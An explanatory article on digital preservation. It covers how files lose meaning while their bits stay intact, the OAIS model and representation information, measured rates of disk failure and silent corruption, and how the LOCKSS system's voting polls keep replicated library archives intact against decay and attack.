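# Digital preservation and the loss of meaning when the bits stay intact

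## What must survive besides the bits for a file to keep its meaning?

Digital preservation keeps digital material usable after the machines and programs that produced it are gone. Libraries, national archives, space agencies and research data centres all do it, and they guard against two kinds of failure. The stored bits, the ones and zeros on a disk or tape, can change or disappear. Or the bits can stay intact while people lose the software, documentation or knowledge they need to interpret them, which makes even a perfect copy useless or, worse, misleading. Archivists use the term "bit preservation" for keeping the bits unchanged. All other preservation work depends on it, but it does not preserve what people need to interpret the bits.

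The distinction also bears on a claim by some writers on advanced AI that a goal could stay fixed for very long periods if someone stored its encoding in many copies with error correction. That depends on how much of a stored object's meaning is in its bits, which archivists have had to work out for ordinary files.

### One file, several readings

In hexadecimal, where each pair of characters stands for one byte (eight bits), the four bytes are 42 F6 E9 79. A program that reads them as a whole number, most significant byte first, gets 1,123,477,881. One that reads them as a standard 32-bit floating-point number gets 123.456. It uses the first bit as the sign (0, so positive), the next eight as an exponent (133, from which the format subtracts 127, leaving 6) and the last 23 as a fraction (about 0.929), which gives (1 + 0.929) × 2⁶. Software for a processor that puts the least significant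 byte first would read the whole number as 2,045,376,066. A text editor set to the Western European character set Latin-1 would show "Böéy". All of these programs are working correctly, and none will report an error.

Suppose the four bytes are meant to be read as a floating-point number, and the number came from a pressure gauge on a storage tank. The bytes don't record the unit or whether the gauge measured from vacuum or from the surrounding air. If the unit was the kilopascal and the gauge measured from vacuum, the pressure was about a fifth above atmospheric pressure. If it measured from the surrounding air, as many industrial gauges do, the absolute pressure was about 224.8 kilopascals, nearly twice as much. If the unit was the pound per square inch, the pressure was at least eight times atmospheric pressure.

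A reader depends on several layers to get from the object on the shelf to the statement "the tank stood at 224.8 kilopascals". Any layer can fail while the others still work. The last column concerns the checksum, a short number that an archive computes from a file and later recomputes to detect any change.

| Layer | What it supplies in the example | Does a checksum reveal its loss? |
|---|---|---|
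| Medium | The tape or disk that holds the physical pattern | There are no bits left to check |
| Drive | The machine that turns the pattern into ones and zeros | There are no bits to check until someone finds a drive |
| Bits | 42 F6 E9 79 | Yes |
| Format | The convention that these four bytes form one floating-point number, most significant byte first | No |
| Software | The program that applies the convention and displays 123.456 | No |
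| Documentation | A note reading "tank pressure, kPa, gauge" | No |
| Background knowledge | That "gauge" means relative to the surrounding air, and that air presses at about 101.3 kPa | No |

Bit preservation covers the top three rows, and storage engineers can measure how often it fails. For the format and software rows, archives mostly rely on migration (converting the file to a newer format) or emulation (imitating the old computer so that the original program runs). The bottom two rows get less attention, although catalogues can record part of that information. Dappert (2009) describes a metadata model that lets an archive record how a value is encoded, its unit of measure, and the algorithm or tool that computed it.

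An archive therefore does not store what a person eventually looks at. InterPARES Trust's *preservation*, a terminology entry from a research collaboration on records, quotes a finding that an archive cannot keep digital material meant for human readers in the form people use, and can keep only the ability to reproduce it.

### Checksums and error-correcting codes

The simplest checksum adds up the bytes. The four bytes here are 66, 246, 233 and 121 in decimal, and they sum to 666. If a fault flips the last bit of the first byte, 66 becomes 67 and the stored number changes from 123.456 to 493.824. The sum becomes 667, so the archive can detect the change. Addition misses some damage, since swapping two bytes leaves the sum at 666, so archives use stronger functions such as SHA-256. It produces a 256-bit number, and nobody has yet published two different files that yield the same one. When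 the recomputed checksum matches the old one, archivists say that the file has kept its fixity, meaning it is unchanged bit for bit.

A checksum detects damage but cannot undo it. Repair takes redundancy, and the crudest kind is to keep three copies and let them vote on every bit. Error-correcting codes do the same job with fewer spare bits. In a code that the mathematician Richard Hamming published in 1950, three extra bits protect four. Take 0100, the first half of the byte 42. Number seven positions from 1 to 7 and put the four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Then choose the bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

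- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The result is 1001100. Suppose a fault flips position 5. The groups that begin with positions 1 and 4 now have an odd number of 1s, while the group that begins with position 2 still has an even number. Adding the starting positions of the odd groups, 1 + 4, gives 5, the position to flip back. Disks and tapes use more powerful codes built on the same idea of overlapping checks.

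All of these methods take only the bits as input. Two people who disagree about whether the file holds a whole number or a pressure will compute the same checksum and the same SHA-256 value, because the file doesn't record which it is. An error-correcting code can restore the original bits but can't recover their meaning.

The theory behind error-correcting codes deliberately leaves out meaning. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, described the engineer's problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. He acknowledged that messages frequently refer to things in the world, but wrote that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". The theory requires only that the message be one of a set of possible messages. The same code can therefore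 protect a symphony or a payroll, but the theory can only guarantee which symbols arrive. An archive can add redundancy to make the chance of a wrong bit about as low as it likes, but this does not reduce the chance that a reader in fifty years will mistake kilopascals for pounds per square inch.

### The OAIS model

Archives take their standard vocabulary for the layers above the bits from the Reference Model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS). The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a body of national space agencies, began developing the model in the 1990s. Space missions leave behind many files like the four-byte one, and the agencies saw that libraries and archives had the same problem. The metadata organisation Dublin Core lists three editions: the first from 2002, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the next year as ISO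 14721; the second from 2012; and the third, identical to ISO 14721:2025, which CCSDS issued in December 2024. The model defines an OAIS as an organisation, with staff, procedures and machines, that has accepted responsibility for keeping information and making it available to a particular group of users. "Open" refers to the forums that develop the standard, not to public access to the holdings.

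The model starts from the data object, which for digital material is a set of bit sequences. The standard's definition of data, in ISO's *Space Data System Practices*, begins "A reinterpretable representation of information". The word "reinterpretable" allows for more than one reading of the same data. A data object becomes information only when combined with representation information. CCSDS's *Information Preparation to Enable Long-Term Use* (2024), a companion standard that reprints definitions from the third edition, describes this as the information that "maps a Data Object into more meaningful concepts". The combination is called an information object. For example, 42 F6 E9 79 is a data object, and the floating-point convention and the note about tank pressure are its representation information. Together they form an information object from which a reader can learn something about a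 tank.

Representation information can be a document or a program. Dal Libraries' *Representation information*, a university library guide, repeats the standard's examples of each. For an image in FITS, an astronomy format, it might be the published FITS standard plus a dictionary of any keywords in the file that the standard does not define. For a JPEG photograph, it might be the viewing software, which implements the JPEG standard and turns the bits into pixels. The guide also quotes a distinction from the standard for auditing archives between general representation information, such as a format specification, and specific representation information, such as the meaning of the individual fields in one dataset. Shared registries, such as the UK National Archives' PRONOM, hold much of the general kind, but the specific kind may exist only in the archive that holds the data. In the tank example,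 thousands of libraries and websites could supply the floating-point convention, but the words "tank pressure, kPa, gauge" may exist in only one place, and the convention could not replace them if they were lost.

Representation information is itself information, so by the model's definition it consists of a data object and further representation information, which has the same two parts, and so on. The note about the tank might be a PDF file, which needs the PDF specification, which is a document in English full of technical terms. The floating-point convention has its own specification, which assumes binary arithmetic. These dependencies branch, and the standard's term for the result is a representation information network. In *OAIS Version 3 Draft Updates*, an account of the revision, Giaretta, Garrett and colleagues (2019) point to the arrow in the model's diagram that loops from representation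 information back to itself.

Taken alone, that definition would oblige an archive to store an explanation of everything. The model avoids this by having each archive name a designated community, the group of users it undertakes to serve. That community has a knowledge base, meaning what its members already know, and a branch of the network can end when it reaches something in that knowledge base. If the community consists of process engineers who read English, the archive doesn't have to explain English or pressure units. Giaretta and colleagues note that, in the limiting case, the representation information can be just a statement that this community, at this time, needs none. They add, quoting the draft, that an archive should take in whatever representation information it can get when the material arrives, since finding it later will probably cost more.

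### How a file loses meaning without changing

The stopping point changes as people's knowledge changes. Suppose the archive received the tank file in 1985 and served engineers at the same company. They all knew that pressures in the plant's logs were relative to the surrounding air, so a note that read only "tank pressure, kPa" was complete for them. By 2060 the readers are historians of industrial accidents. They have the file, a matching checksum, a program that displays 123.456 and the note giving the unit. They conclude that the tank was barely above atmospheric pressure, which is wrong by about 101 kilopascals. Nobody had recorded that the pressures were relative to the surrounding air, because when it would have been easy to write down, everybody knew it.

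The standard has become more explicit about this danger. In the first edition, CCSDS's *Reference Model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS)* (2002), the scope statement describes the long term as long enough to be concerned with changing technologies "or with a changing user community". The third edition separately lists changes in the community's knowledge base, in the community itself, and in the archive's definition of the community. The archive itself makes the last of these changes. For example, a company archive that passes to a public museum may quickly widen its designated community from engineers to everyone, and its documentation then falls short of what its readers need. CCSDS's companion standard lists tacit knowledge, like hardware and software, as something whose change alters how much accompanying information the data need.

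Fixity checks miss this kind of loss, and the third edition helps show why. The model attaches to each preserved object a set of records about its origin, context, identifiers, access rights and fixity. In earlier editions, these records covered both the data object and its representation information. Giaretta and colleagues explain that any change to the representation network therefore meant changing every record. The revisers tied the records to the data object alone, which, they observe, is how most archives already worked. This makes sense for an auditor, who can recompute a checksum on a definite set of files. As a result, though, a clean fixity report covers the four bytes but not the note or how readers interpret it. An archive can and should run separate fixity checks on its representation information, as the revised text points out, but it cannot take a checksum of what engineers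 know.

An archive can keep checking whether its users still understand its files. The 2012 edition of the audit standard, ISO 16363, already required archives to have a way to notice when representation information had become inadequate for the designated community, and to bring material back up to the required level when it failed a test of understandability. Dal Libraries' first suggestion for meeting such requirements is to survey the users. The third edition of OAIS adds a named function, Preservation Watch, which gathers reports on changes in technology, in the designated community and in the archive's own finances and politics. It also adds a section on adding representation information. Earlier editions described migration and ways of keeping old software in service at length, but said little explicitly about leaving the data alone and improving the explanation. For the tank file,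 someone could add "gauge pressure: add about 101.3 for the absolute value" to the note, which would make the meaning recoverable again without changing any of the four bytes.

### Testing whether anyone understands

All this depends heavily on the designated community, which is loosely defined. ISO defines it as "an identified group of potential Consumers" whom the archive expects to understand the material. The group can include several user communities, and the archive decides who belongs to it and can revise that decision later.

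It is fair to object that failure is poorly defined. If the historians misread the tank file, the archive can reply that it only promised to serve engineers. A national library has the opposite problem because it serves more or less the whole public. Nobody can write down everything the public knows, so nobody can tell how much explanation is enough. The word "understand" is just as vague. The historians in the example believe they understand the file perfectly well, so a survey would record them as satisfied even if they had misread it.

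The people who revised the standard accepted at least part of this. Giaretta and colleagues report a feeling that the meaning of usability needed to be clearer and easier to test. The revisers added a new term, the preservation objective, which Giaretta and colleagues in 2019 and CCSDS in 2024 both defined as "A specific achievable aim which can be carried out using the Information Object". In the second edition, representation information was whatever maps a data object into more meaningful concepts. The third edition adds that the mapping is there so that people can understand the object in ways that the preservation objectives exemplify. The definition of the designated community gained the same qualification. According to ISO's foreword, the change was meant to make "independently understandable" more consistently testable. The model uses that phrase for information that its users can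 understand without special help, such as a telephone call to the person who made it.

The 2019 draft came with four examples, each with a way to check it:

- An archive might aim to render a document, image or sound in a form close enough to the original, and check by looking at the page or by comparing the colours or the sound spectrum.
- It might aim to process a dataset into the expected products, and compare them with products made when the data arrived.
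- It might aim for users to understand a dataset well enough to derive a result from it, such as the density of electrons in the upper atmosphere, and compare that with an earlier result.
- It might aim for performers to stage an artistic work again, and compare the outcome with a recording.

For the tank file, an archivist in 1985 could have written, "State the absolute pressure in the tank. Answer: 224.8 kPa." A historian who answers 123.5 has failed, however confident she feels, and the archive learns that its note is too short. This test improves on the older standard because it has a recorded answer, an outside auditor can run it, and an archive that has written the task down will find it harder to excuse a failure by redefining its users afterwards. LIBNOVA's *Preservation Objectives*, documentation from a supplier of preservation software, uses the term in the same practical way. An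 archive can use an objective to help judge whether an object has enough representation information, and one object may have several objectives.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Someone from the designated community has to take the test, so the national library still has to decide whom to ask. The archive also sets the task, and the draft's examples differ greatly in how much they demand. Checking that a document is readable tests the format and the software. Deriving an electron density also tests the documentation and requires a good deal of physics. Giaretta and colleagues say only that auditors can use preservation objectives "where they are available", so an archive may have few of them, or undemanding ones. For the tank file, "display the stored number" would meet the definition of a preservation objective as well as "state the absolute pressure" would. A reader who has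 never heard of gauge pressure can display the number but will still put the pressure in the tank at little more than half its true value.

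## How do stored bits decay, and how often?

A storage device can lose bits by failing outright, as when a disk's motor seizes and nothing on it can be read. It can also keep working but fail to read one small area. On a disk the smallest such area is a sector, traditionally 512 bytes, and engineers call the fault a latent sector error because it goes unnoticed until something tries to read that sector. In both cases the device reports a problem, so the archive can fetch another copy if it has one. With silent corruption, the device returns the wrong bits and reports success. The archive may then copy the damaged file into its backups, unless someone compares checksums first.

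### What changes in each medium

A hard disk stores bits as a pattern of tiny magnetised regions on a spinning platter, and a head flying just above the surface reads and writes them. The magnetisation fades slowly, and the disk's moving parts often wear out first. Manufacturers give disks a nominal life of about five years. Before that, a loose particle can scratch the platter, or the head can fly too high during a write and leave a signal too weak to read back. The drive's error-correcting code repairs small faults, and the drive reports a read error when there are too many to repair.

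Tape also stores data magnetically, but its cartridge has no motor or electronics. Its weak point is the bond between the magnetic coating and the plastic ribbon. An essay on digital preservation from Rutgers University explains that as the bond ages, the coating can come off on the drive's heads, so trying to read the tape destroys it. Outcomes vary widely in the essay's examples. NASA's tapes from the 1970s Viking missions to Mars began to dry out and crack, and the agency moved the data to CDs in the 1990s. But in December 2025, Al Kossow of the Computer History Museum read a 1970s tape of the Unix operating system and found errors in only two blocks.

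Flash memory, the kind in USB sticks and solid-state drives, stores bits as electric charge trapped in cells. The charge leaks away, and every write wears the cell, so heavily used cells leak sooner. Even flash left on a shelf can lose data after some years, particularly in a warm place.

In a writable CD or DVD, a laser marks spots in a layer of organic dye, and the dye degrades. The Rutgers essay puts the life of older cyanine dyes at around 50 years and that of azo dyes at decades, and reports claims of more than 100 years for phthalocyanine. These lifetimes depend on the quality of the disc, the speed at which it was written and how it was stored. A scratch on the label side can also remove part of the layer that reflects the laser.

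Flash and optical drives also use error-correcting codes and normally report an area they can't recover, but only when something reads that area, so damage to a disc in storage goes unnoticed until then. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* (Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues, 2005) points out that people rarely open most items in an archive, so errors would accumulate in a system that found them only when a user asked for a file. Archives therefore need to read everything back on a schedule.

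### How often whole disks fail

Disk manufacturers rate reliability as a mean time to failure, often a million hours or more. A million hours is about 114 years, and eWeek's *Hard Disk MTBF* notes that hard disks had existed for only 50 years when it was published. Manufacturers therefore extrapolate the figure from shorter tests, and it makes sense only as a failure rate across many disks. A year has 8,760 hours, so a mean of a million hours implies that about 0.88% of disks will fail each year.

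Schroeder and Gibson (2007), in *Disk failures in the real world*, compared disk manufacturers' reliability ratings with replacement records from supercomputing centres and internet companies. Their seven data sets covered about 100,000 disks over periods of one month to five years. The datasheets implied annual failure rates between 0.58% and 0.88%, but operators replaced about 3% of their disks a year, and as many as 13.5% in one group still within its nominal life.

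Some of those disks were probably fine, since one manufacturer had reported finding no fault in 43% of the disks customers returned. Even after Schroeder and Gibson scaled their rates down by that proportion, most of the rates were still more than twice the datasheet figure.

In the supercomputer with the longest records, disk replacements rose almost from the start, and in years four and five they ran at seven to ten times the datasheet rate. Engineers had generally expected a disk's failure rate to settle after the first year and stay low until about the fifth. Replacements also came in clusters. Staff replaced 20 or more disks in nearly a fifth of months, but if disks had failed independently at a constant average rate, the chance of such a month would have been below 0.24%. Ageing explains part of the clustering, but Schroeder and Gibson found that even within single years, the number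 of replacements in one week predicted the number in the next.

Disks in one room share the same heat and power supply, and often come from the same production run. In October 2006, one site replaced 11,000 disks after frequent errors during writing. The customer and the manufacturer eventually attributed the errors to a lubricant breaking down. The replacement rates above don't include that batch. An archive that had kept all its copies on those disks could have lost several at once, even if the average replacement rate was low.

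Failure rates are now lower at one large operator, the cloud storage company Backblaze, which has published figures on its own disks since 2013. Backblaze (2026) gave an annual failure rate of 1.36% for 2025, across 344,196 drives. The rate rose from 1.13% in the last quarter of 2025 to 1.24% in the first quarter of 2026, when 1,030 drives failed, according to Mynavi News' *Seagate・東芝・HGSTのHDD故障率は?* (2026). Doyle (2026), in *Q2 2026 Drive Stats*, covered 354,415 drives for the second quarter. Of these, 1,498 failed, an annual rate of 1.73% and the highest for some time, as ITmedia's *最も壊れやすかったHDD”はどのモデル？* reports.

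Age again seems to matter. The model with the highest failure rate that quarter, 9.33%, had been running for eight and a half years on average, while a newer model with an average age of 19 months had a rate of 0.55%. The two models also differ in design, and the 9.33% is based on only 22 failures.

Backblaze tests drives before installing them and misses failures on a drive's first day, so these figures don't show that disks have become about twice as reliable since 2007. The company counts a failure when a drive in yesterday's log is missing from today's and does not return within a few days. A drive that fails on its first day isn't in any earlier log, so it is never counted. Mynavi News reports that the company noticed the gap in 2026, when a group of drives with mechanical defects included a good number that failed on arrival. Backblaze considers such failures fairly rare, but now asks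 researchers to treat its data as covering only disks that survived their first day.

### Unreadable sectors and silent corruption

A disk can damage files long before it fails. The largest field study of this comes from the storage company Network Appliance, whose systems wrote a checksum beside every 4-kilobyte block and verified it at each read. Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, examined logs from 1.53 million disks over 41 months, starting in January 2004. They separated "nearline" disks, the cheaper type with the interface common in desktop computers, from "enterprise" disks. They then set their results beside an earlier study of latent sector errors that had used the same data:

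| Share of disks affected in a year | Nearline | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable sectors, which the drive reports | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| Checksum mismatches, which the drive does not report | 0.466% | 0.042% |

Silent corruption was much rarer than reported errors, but in a store of 10,000 nearline disks it would still have affected about 47 a year.

Much of this decay has causes unrelated to magnetism. Modern drives and the controllers that connect them to computers each run hundreds of thousands of lines of their own software, known as firmware. A bug or fault there can cause a torn write, in which only part of a block reaches the disk; a misdirected write, in which a block lands in the wrong place and overwrites something else; or a lost write, in which the drive confirms that it has saved the data but never does. A checksum stored beside the data can fail to reveal a lost write, because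 the old block and its old checksum are still there and still match. Network Appliance's systems guarded against this by also recording which file each block belonged to. An archive gets similar protection by keeping its checksums apart from its files.

Silent corruption clusters even more than disk failure does. Of the corrupt disks, 1% produced more than half of the roughly 400,000 checksum mismatches. About 0.66% of nearline disks developed a mismatch in their first 17 months, and around 60% of those had more than one. In one storage system, 92 disks were corrupt. Bairavasundaram and colleagues put the probability of independent faults causing this at less than one in a trillion, and suggest that the disks shared a faulty component such as a controller.

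The systems could usually repair a bad block from redundant data on neighbouring disks, but might not be able to if they found it too late. On nearline disks, about 8% of mismatches were found only while the system was rebuilding the contents of another disk, when it had less redundancy left. Routine checks, which read each group of disks about once every two weeks, were the first to detect about half of the mismatches.

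Engineers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wrote a program that writes a known pattern to a disk, reads it back and raises an alert if the two differ (Kelemen, 2007, *Silent Corruptions*). Bernd Panzer-Steindel of CERN reported results from this kind of test in *Data Integrity*, summarised in StorageMojo's *cerns data corruption research* (2007). The test wrote a 2-gigabyte file on more than 3,000 computers every two hours for five weeks, and found 500 errors on 100 of them. About 80% of the errors affected regions of 64 kilobytes and came from a single bug, a conflict between one manufacturer's disk firmware and another's controller cards. CERN fixed the bug by updating the firmware on 3,000 drives.

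CERN also checked 33,700 files of real data, totaling 8.7 terabytes, and found 22 corrupt, or about one in 1,500. Kelemen quotes a specification of one wrong bit in 10¹⁴ for a desktop disk. At that rate, reading all 8.7 terabytes (about 7 × 10¹³ bits) once should have produced fewer than one wrong bit on average. But the specification covers only the disk. A byte traveling from the network to the disk also passes through memory about six times, and through cables and controllers, and each step adds errors.

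The CERN rate is hard to apply elsewhere because a firmware bug that CERN has since removed caused most of the errors in the write tests. The summary also doesn't show how many errors were on the disks and how many arose as the data travelled back, where a second read might have returned the right bits. Still, the measurement shows that a component's specification can be a poor guide to the whole system.

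Later work has found processors that corrupt data before it reaches any disk. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit and colleagues at Facebook traced a set of missing files to one faulty processor core, which gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. A decompression program used this type of calculation to work out file sizes, got zero for some files and left them out. If an archive computes a file's first checksum after such an error, the checksum will match the damaged file from then on.

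### Threats beyond the hardware

Field studies count disks because operators log disks. Rosenthal and colleagues, who at the time were developing the LOCKSS system of replicated archives at Stanford, drew up a much broader list of threats that a preservation system should either defend against or openly exclude. They did not sort the threats by whether the bits survive, but the distinction is usually easy to draw:

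| Threat | What happens to the bits |
|---|---|
| Media failure | Destroyed, a few at a time or all at once |
| Hardware failure | Intact after most power cuts; a burnt-out component can destroy them |
| Software failure | Either: a bug may overwrite files or only block access to them |
| Communication errors | Altered or missing in the copy that arrives; the original stays intact |
| Failure of network services | Intact, but the web address no longer leads to them |
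| Media and hardware obsolescence | Intact at first, but no working drive can read them |
| Software obsolescence | Intact, but no program can interpret them |
| Operator error | Either, since a mistaken command may delete files or merely misplace them |
| Natural disaster | Usually destroyed at the affected site |
| External attack | Either: an intruder may delete, alter or lock files |
| Internal attack | The same, by someone with authorised access |
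| Economic failure | Intact until someone switches off, sells or neglects the machines |
| Organisational failure | Intact until a successor discards them, or no successor appears |

Adding copies can protect an archive against threats that destroy bits, provided that the same event doesn't reach every copy, but it doesn't help with software obsolescence. Economic and organisational threats often lead to the loss of bits that were still intact. For example, NASA recorded the original television signal from the Apollo 11 moonwalk on telemetry tapes and could not find them decades later. The most likely explanation, given in the Rutgers essay, is that NASA erased the tapes, which had not decayed, and reused them during a tape shortage.

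The threats also tend to occur together. Operators dealing with a flood or a failed server make more mistakes, and failing hardware puts software into states nobody has tested. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that failure estimates usually assume that failures are independent, and that even small correlations can make those estimates "wildly optimistic".

No rates are available for most of the causes of data loss listed. Rosenthal and colleagues had heard of several incidents but could not cite them, because institutions tend to cover up such losses. The researchers proposed a no-fault reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. Without such a system, the best figures available are the rates for disks, which leave out operator error, attack and loss of funding.

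### Media meant to last for centuries

Several groups have tried to avoid constantly replacing disks and tapes by storing data in materials that hardly decay. In February 2026, Microsoft's Project Silica team reported in *Nature* that it had stored 4.8 terabytes in a glass plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. Very short laser pulses make tiny marks at hundreds of depths in the glass. From heating tests, the team estimated that such marks could last more than 10,000 years. A microscope photographs each layer, and a trained neural network decodes the images. A future reader would need an equivalent microscope and either that network or a description of the marks good enough to build another decoder.

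Photographic film is easier to read. In 2020 the software-hosting company GitHub put 21 terabytes of public source code on 186 reels of film and stored them in a disused coal mine in the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard. It expects the film to last 1,000 years. Each frame looks like a dense QR code. The reels also carry a guide to decoding the data, written in ordinary text that a person can read with a light and a magnifying lens. The guide helps only someone who can read one of its languages and build or obtain a scanner and a computer.

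DNA packs data far more densely than either. An encoder translates the bits into the four chemical letters A, C, G and T, and a laboratory synthesises strands with that sequence. In 2015 Grass and colleagues at ETH Zurich wrote 83 kilobytes this way, sealed the strands in silica particles and kept them at 70 °C for a week, which they calculated to be equivalent to about 2,000 years in central Europe. An error-correcting code then let them recover the text perfectly. Biologists will probably own sequencing machines for as long as they study DNA, so the reading device may be less of a worry than with glass. But a sequencer returns only the letters, and a future reader would also need the table for turning them back into bits, which Grass and colleagues devised themselves.

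The lifetimes given for glass and DNA are extrapolated from short tests at high temperatures, much as a disk's million-hour mean time to failure is extrapolated from short factory tests. The chemistry of glass may well make the extrapolation safer, but nobody has field records for glass comparable to those Schroeder and Gibson collected for disks.

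## How do replicated archives such as LOCKSS keep the bits intact?

No affordable storage device is certain to keep its bits, so archives keep several copies and use the good ones to replace the bad. To do this, they have to notice that a copy has gone bad while a good one still exists, and decide which is right when two copies differ. Stanford's LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") system handles both problems by having computers at many libraries compare their holdings and vote.

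### Why libraries wanted copies of their own

A library that subscribed to a paper journal owned the volumes it had paid for. Other libraries had the same volumes, so a fire or theft in one building rarely eliminated the last copy. When journals moved to the Web, subscribers got access to the publisher's copy instead. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes this as a change from buying to renting. A library that stops paying may lose the back issues too, and if the publisher closes, everyone may lose them.

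The LOCKSS Program's *Changing LOCKSS* traces the idea to a walk in the woods, where the librarian Vicky Reich and the computer scientist David Rosenthal planned a digital version of what paper had provided by accident. Each library would run a cheap computer, now called a LOCKSS box, to collect the journals it subscribed to from the publishers' websites. If a publisher's page later disappeared, the box would supply its copy to the library's own readers at the old web address. Maniatis and colleagues calculated that a PC costing under $1,000 could hold about 210 years of the largest journal they had found.

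With a backup, one organisation copies its own master, so all the copies usually depend on the same budget, staff and passwords. LOCKSS has no master. Each library collects its copy independently and keeps it on its own machine, and when copies differ, no central authority can declare one version correct or order the others to change. The designers wanted this partly to guard against censorship, since journals contain information that powerful people might want to alter or suppress.

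Copyright law was another reason to keep separate copies. In the United States, libraries needed the publisher's permission to preserve web material. Publishers were wary of letting a central archive republish their journals, but objected less to a subscribing library keeping a copy for readers who already had access. Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues (2005), in *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, say that LOCKSS trades "extra replicas for fewer lawyers". LOCKSS therefore aimed to make each copy cheap to keep, even if that meant keeping far more copies than safety required.

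### How a poll works

The boxes check one another through polls. CLOCKSS, an archive that libraries and publishers govern jointly and that uses the LOCKSS software, describes the procedure in documents it prepared for auditors:

1. A box chooses one of its archival units at random. An archival unit is usually one year's run of a journal. The box that starts the poll is the poller.
2. The poller takes a random sample of the other boxes, invites them to vote and sends each one a fresh random number.
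3. Each voter generates a random number of its own. For every web address in its copy of the unit, it joins the two random numbers to the stored file and computes a checksum of the result. It sends the poller a list of the addresses and checksums.
4. The poller does the same calculation on its own files, using each voter's pair of random numbers, and compares the results address by address.
5. If one of its files is missing, differs from the consensus or no longer matches the checksum recorded at storage, the poller requests a new copy from a voter that agreed with the consensus.
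6. The poller checks that the new copy matches the consensus too.

The random numbers stop a box from answering with a checksum it computed years earlier, when the file was still good. Each poll needs a different answer, which a box can produce only by rereading the whole file. Polling therefore also provides the routine reading that exposes hidden disk damage.

In simulations by Maniatis and colleagues, the poller invites 20 boxes to vote, needs at least 10 valid votes, and accepts a result only if no more than 3 votes are in the minority. If exactly 10 boxes vote and 7 or more match the poller's copy, the poller keeps it and schedules another poll. If 3 or fewer match, it treats its copy as damaged, fetches a replacement from one of the boxes that disagreed, and counts the votes again. If 4, 5 or 6 match, it raises an alarm, and library staff have to contact the other institutions, compare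 the copies and work out what happened.

A simple majority rule would settle a close poll automatically, perhaps in an attacker's favour, when a person ought to investigate. Random decay almost never damages two copies in the same way, so a box with a decayed file will disagree with nearly all the others, while a box with a good file will agree with nearly all of them. A close result suggests that several boxes hold the same altered version, most likely because someone put it there.

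A box will normally repair another box's file only if that box showed in an earlier poll that it once held the same content. This protects publishers, because a library can't use a repair request to obtain a journal it never paid for. According to the LOCKSS Program's *Global LOCKSS Network*, a box with a damaged file in the main library network first tries the publisher's website, and turns to another library only if the publisher no longer has the material.

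CLOCKSS's auditors asked to see a repair, so staff set up five boxes with made-up content and damaged one file on one of them. That box called a poll, which showed that its copy of the file didn't match the copies on the other four. It fetched a replacement, counted the votes again and found complete agreement. The demonstration took less than a minute, but a poll on real journals takes hours.

### Why the system is slow and avoids lasting secrets

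Much of the delay is deliberate. Maniatis and colleagues reasoned that a preservation system exists to prevent change and never needs to change anything quickly. Each box calls a poll on each archival unit about once every three months, on its own timetable, and no message from another machine can make it call one sooner. Since a box replaces a file only after losing a poll it called itself, attackers who want to plant an altered version have to wait for each library's next poll, however much computing power they have.

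Polls also require a lot of computing by design. A box that requests a vote must first do a slow calculation and attach proof that it did so, and a box that votes must do the same. For a unit that takes two minutes to checksum, the poller spends about 17 minutes of computing on each voter, or nearly six hours for 20 voters. The libraries' boxes can spare the time because they have little else to do. Anyone posing as thousands of boxes has to do the same work for each false identity, and keep doing it.

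LOCKSS also limits how quickly new boxes can influence polls. Each box keeps a list of boxes it might invite to vote. When it calls a poll, the voters nominate others, and the poller asks some of those to vote too, but doesn't count their votes towards the result. A nominee joins the list only if its vote agrees with the outcome. The poller then removes the voters whose votes counted and adds a few boxes from a separate list of "friends", institutions that its own librarians know. This makes it hard for a group of hostile machines to fill the list by nominating one another.

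LOCKSS does not rely on publishers' digital signatures to settle which copy is right. A publisher could sign each file with a private key, a secret number known only to the publisher, and any library could check the signature decades later. Publishers did not sign their articles in 2003, but the LOCKSS designers' deeper objection was that someone would have to keep the key secret for as long as the archive lasted. Maniatis and colleagues consider such a secret nearly impossible to copy, audit, repair or replace. Giuli and colleagues add that signatures are useful only while the mathematics behind them remains unbroken. LOCKSS boxes do encrypt their messages, but they create new keys for each poll and throw them away afterwards.

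These choices have drawbacks. Without lasting keys, a box can't prove that it is the same machine that voted last year, so the design relies on recent work instead of identity or past good behaviour. A box also keeps to its timetable even in an emergency, so one that loses a whole disk may need several polling intervals to recover unless its staff step in.

### What simulated attackers could do

The system's designers tested it by simulation because a real test would take decades. Maniatis and colleagues modelled 1,000 boxes that all held the same archival unit. The simulated attackers tried to replace it everywhere with an altered version before anyone noticed. They began by taking over between 1% and 40% of the boxes at once, and had unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of the voting rules. For up to 20 simulated years, the captured boxes behaved properly except that they nominated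 only one another. Then, for up to 10 years, they voted for the altered version whenever they had enough votes to win without causing an alarm.

The damage counted as irrecoverable once more than half the boxes were captured or holding the altered version. At the best setting tested, in which each box drew a tenth of its list from its friends after every poll, the damage was never irrecoverable when the attackers started with 34% of the boxes or fewer. Between 35% and 40%, it was irrecoverable in at most 12% of runs. At 34%, the attack raised a reader's chance of getting a bad copy by only 2.7 percentage points beyond the harm done by the initial takeover. Attackers who started with 8% had to behave well for more than 16 years to fill 40% of the places on other boxes' lists, and needed another year to corrupt a further 0.8% of the copies.

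The results were much worse at other settings. When boxes drew only 4% of their list from friends, attackers could cause irrecoverable damage once they held about 23% of the boxes. At the lowest settings, their chance of success reached 63%.

False alarms were rare. With each box suffering unnoticed damage every five years, some box in the network raised a false alarm about every 44 days, which is once every 120 years for the average library. Real damage was rarer, and in more than 200 machine-years of testing the team had seen it affect polls at only one box.

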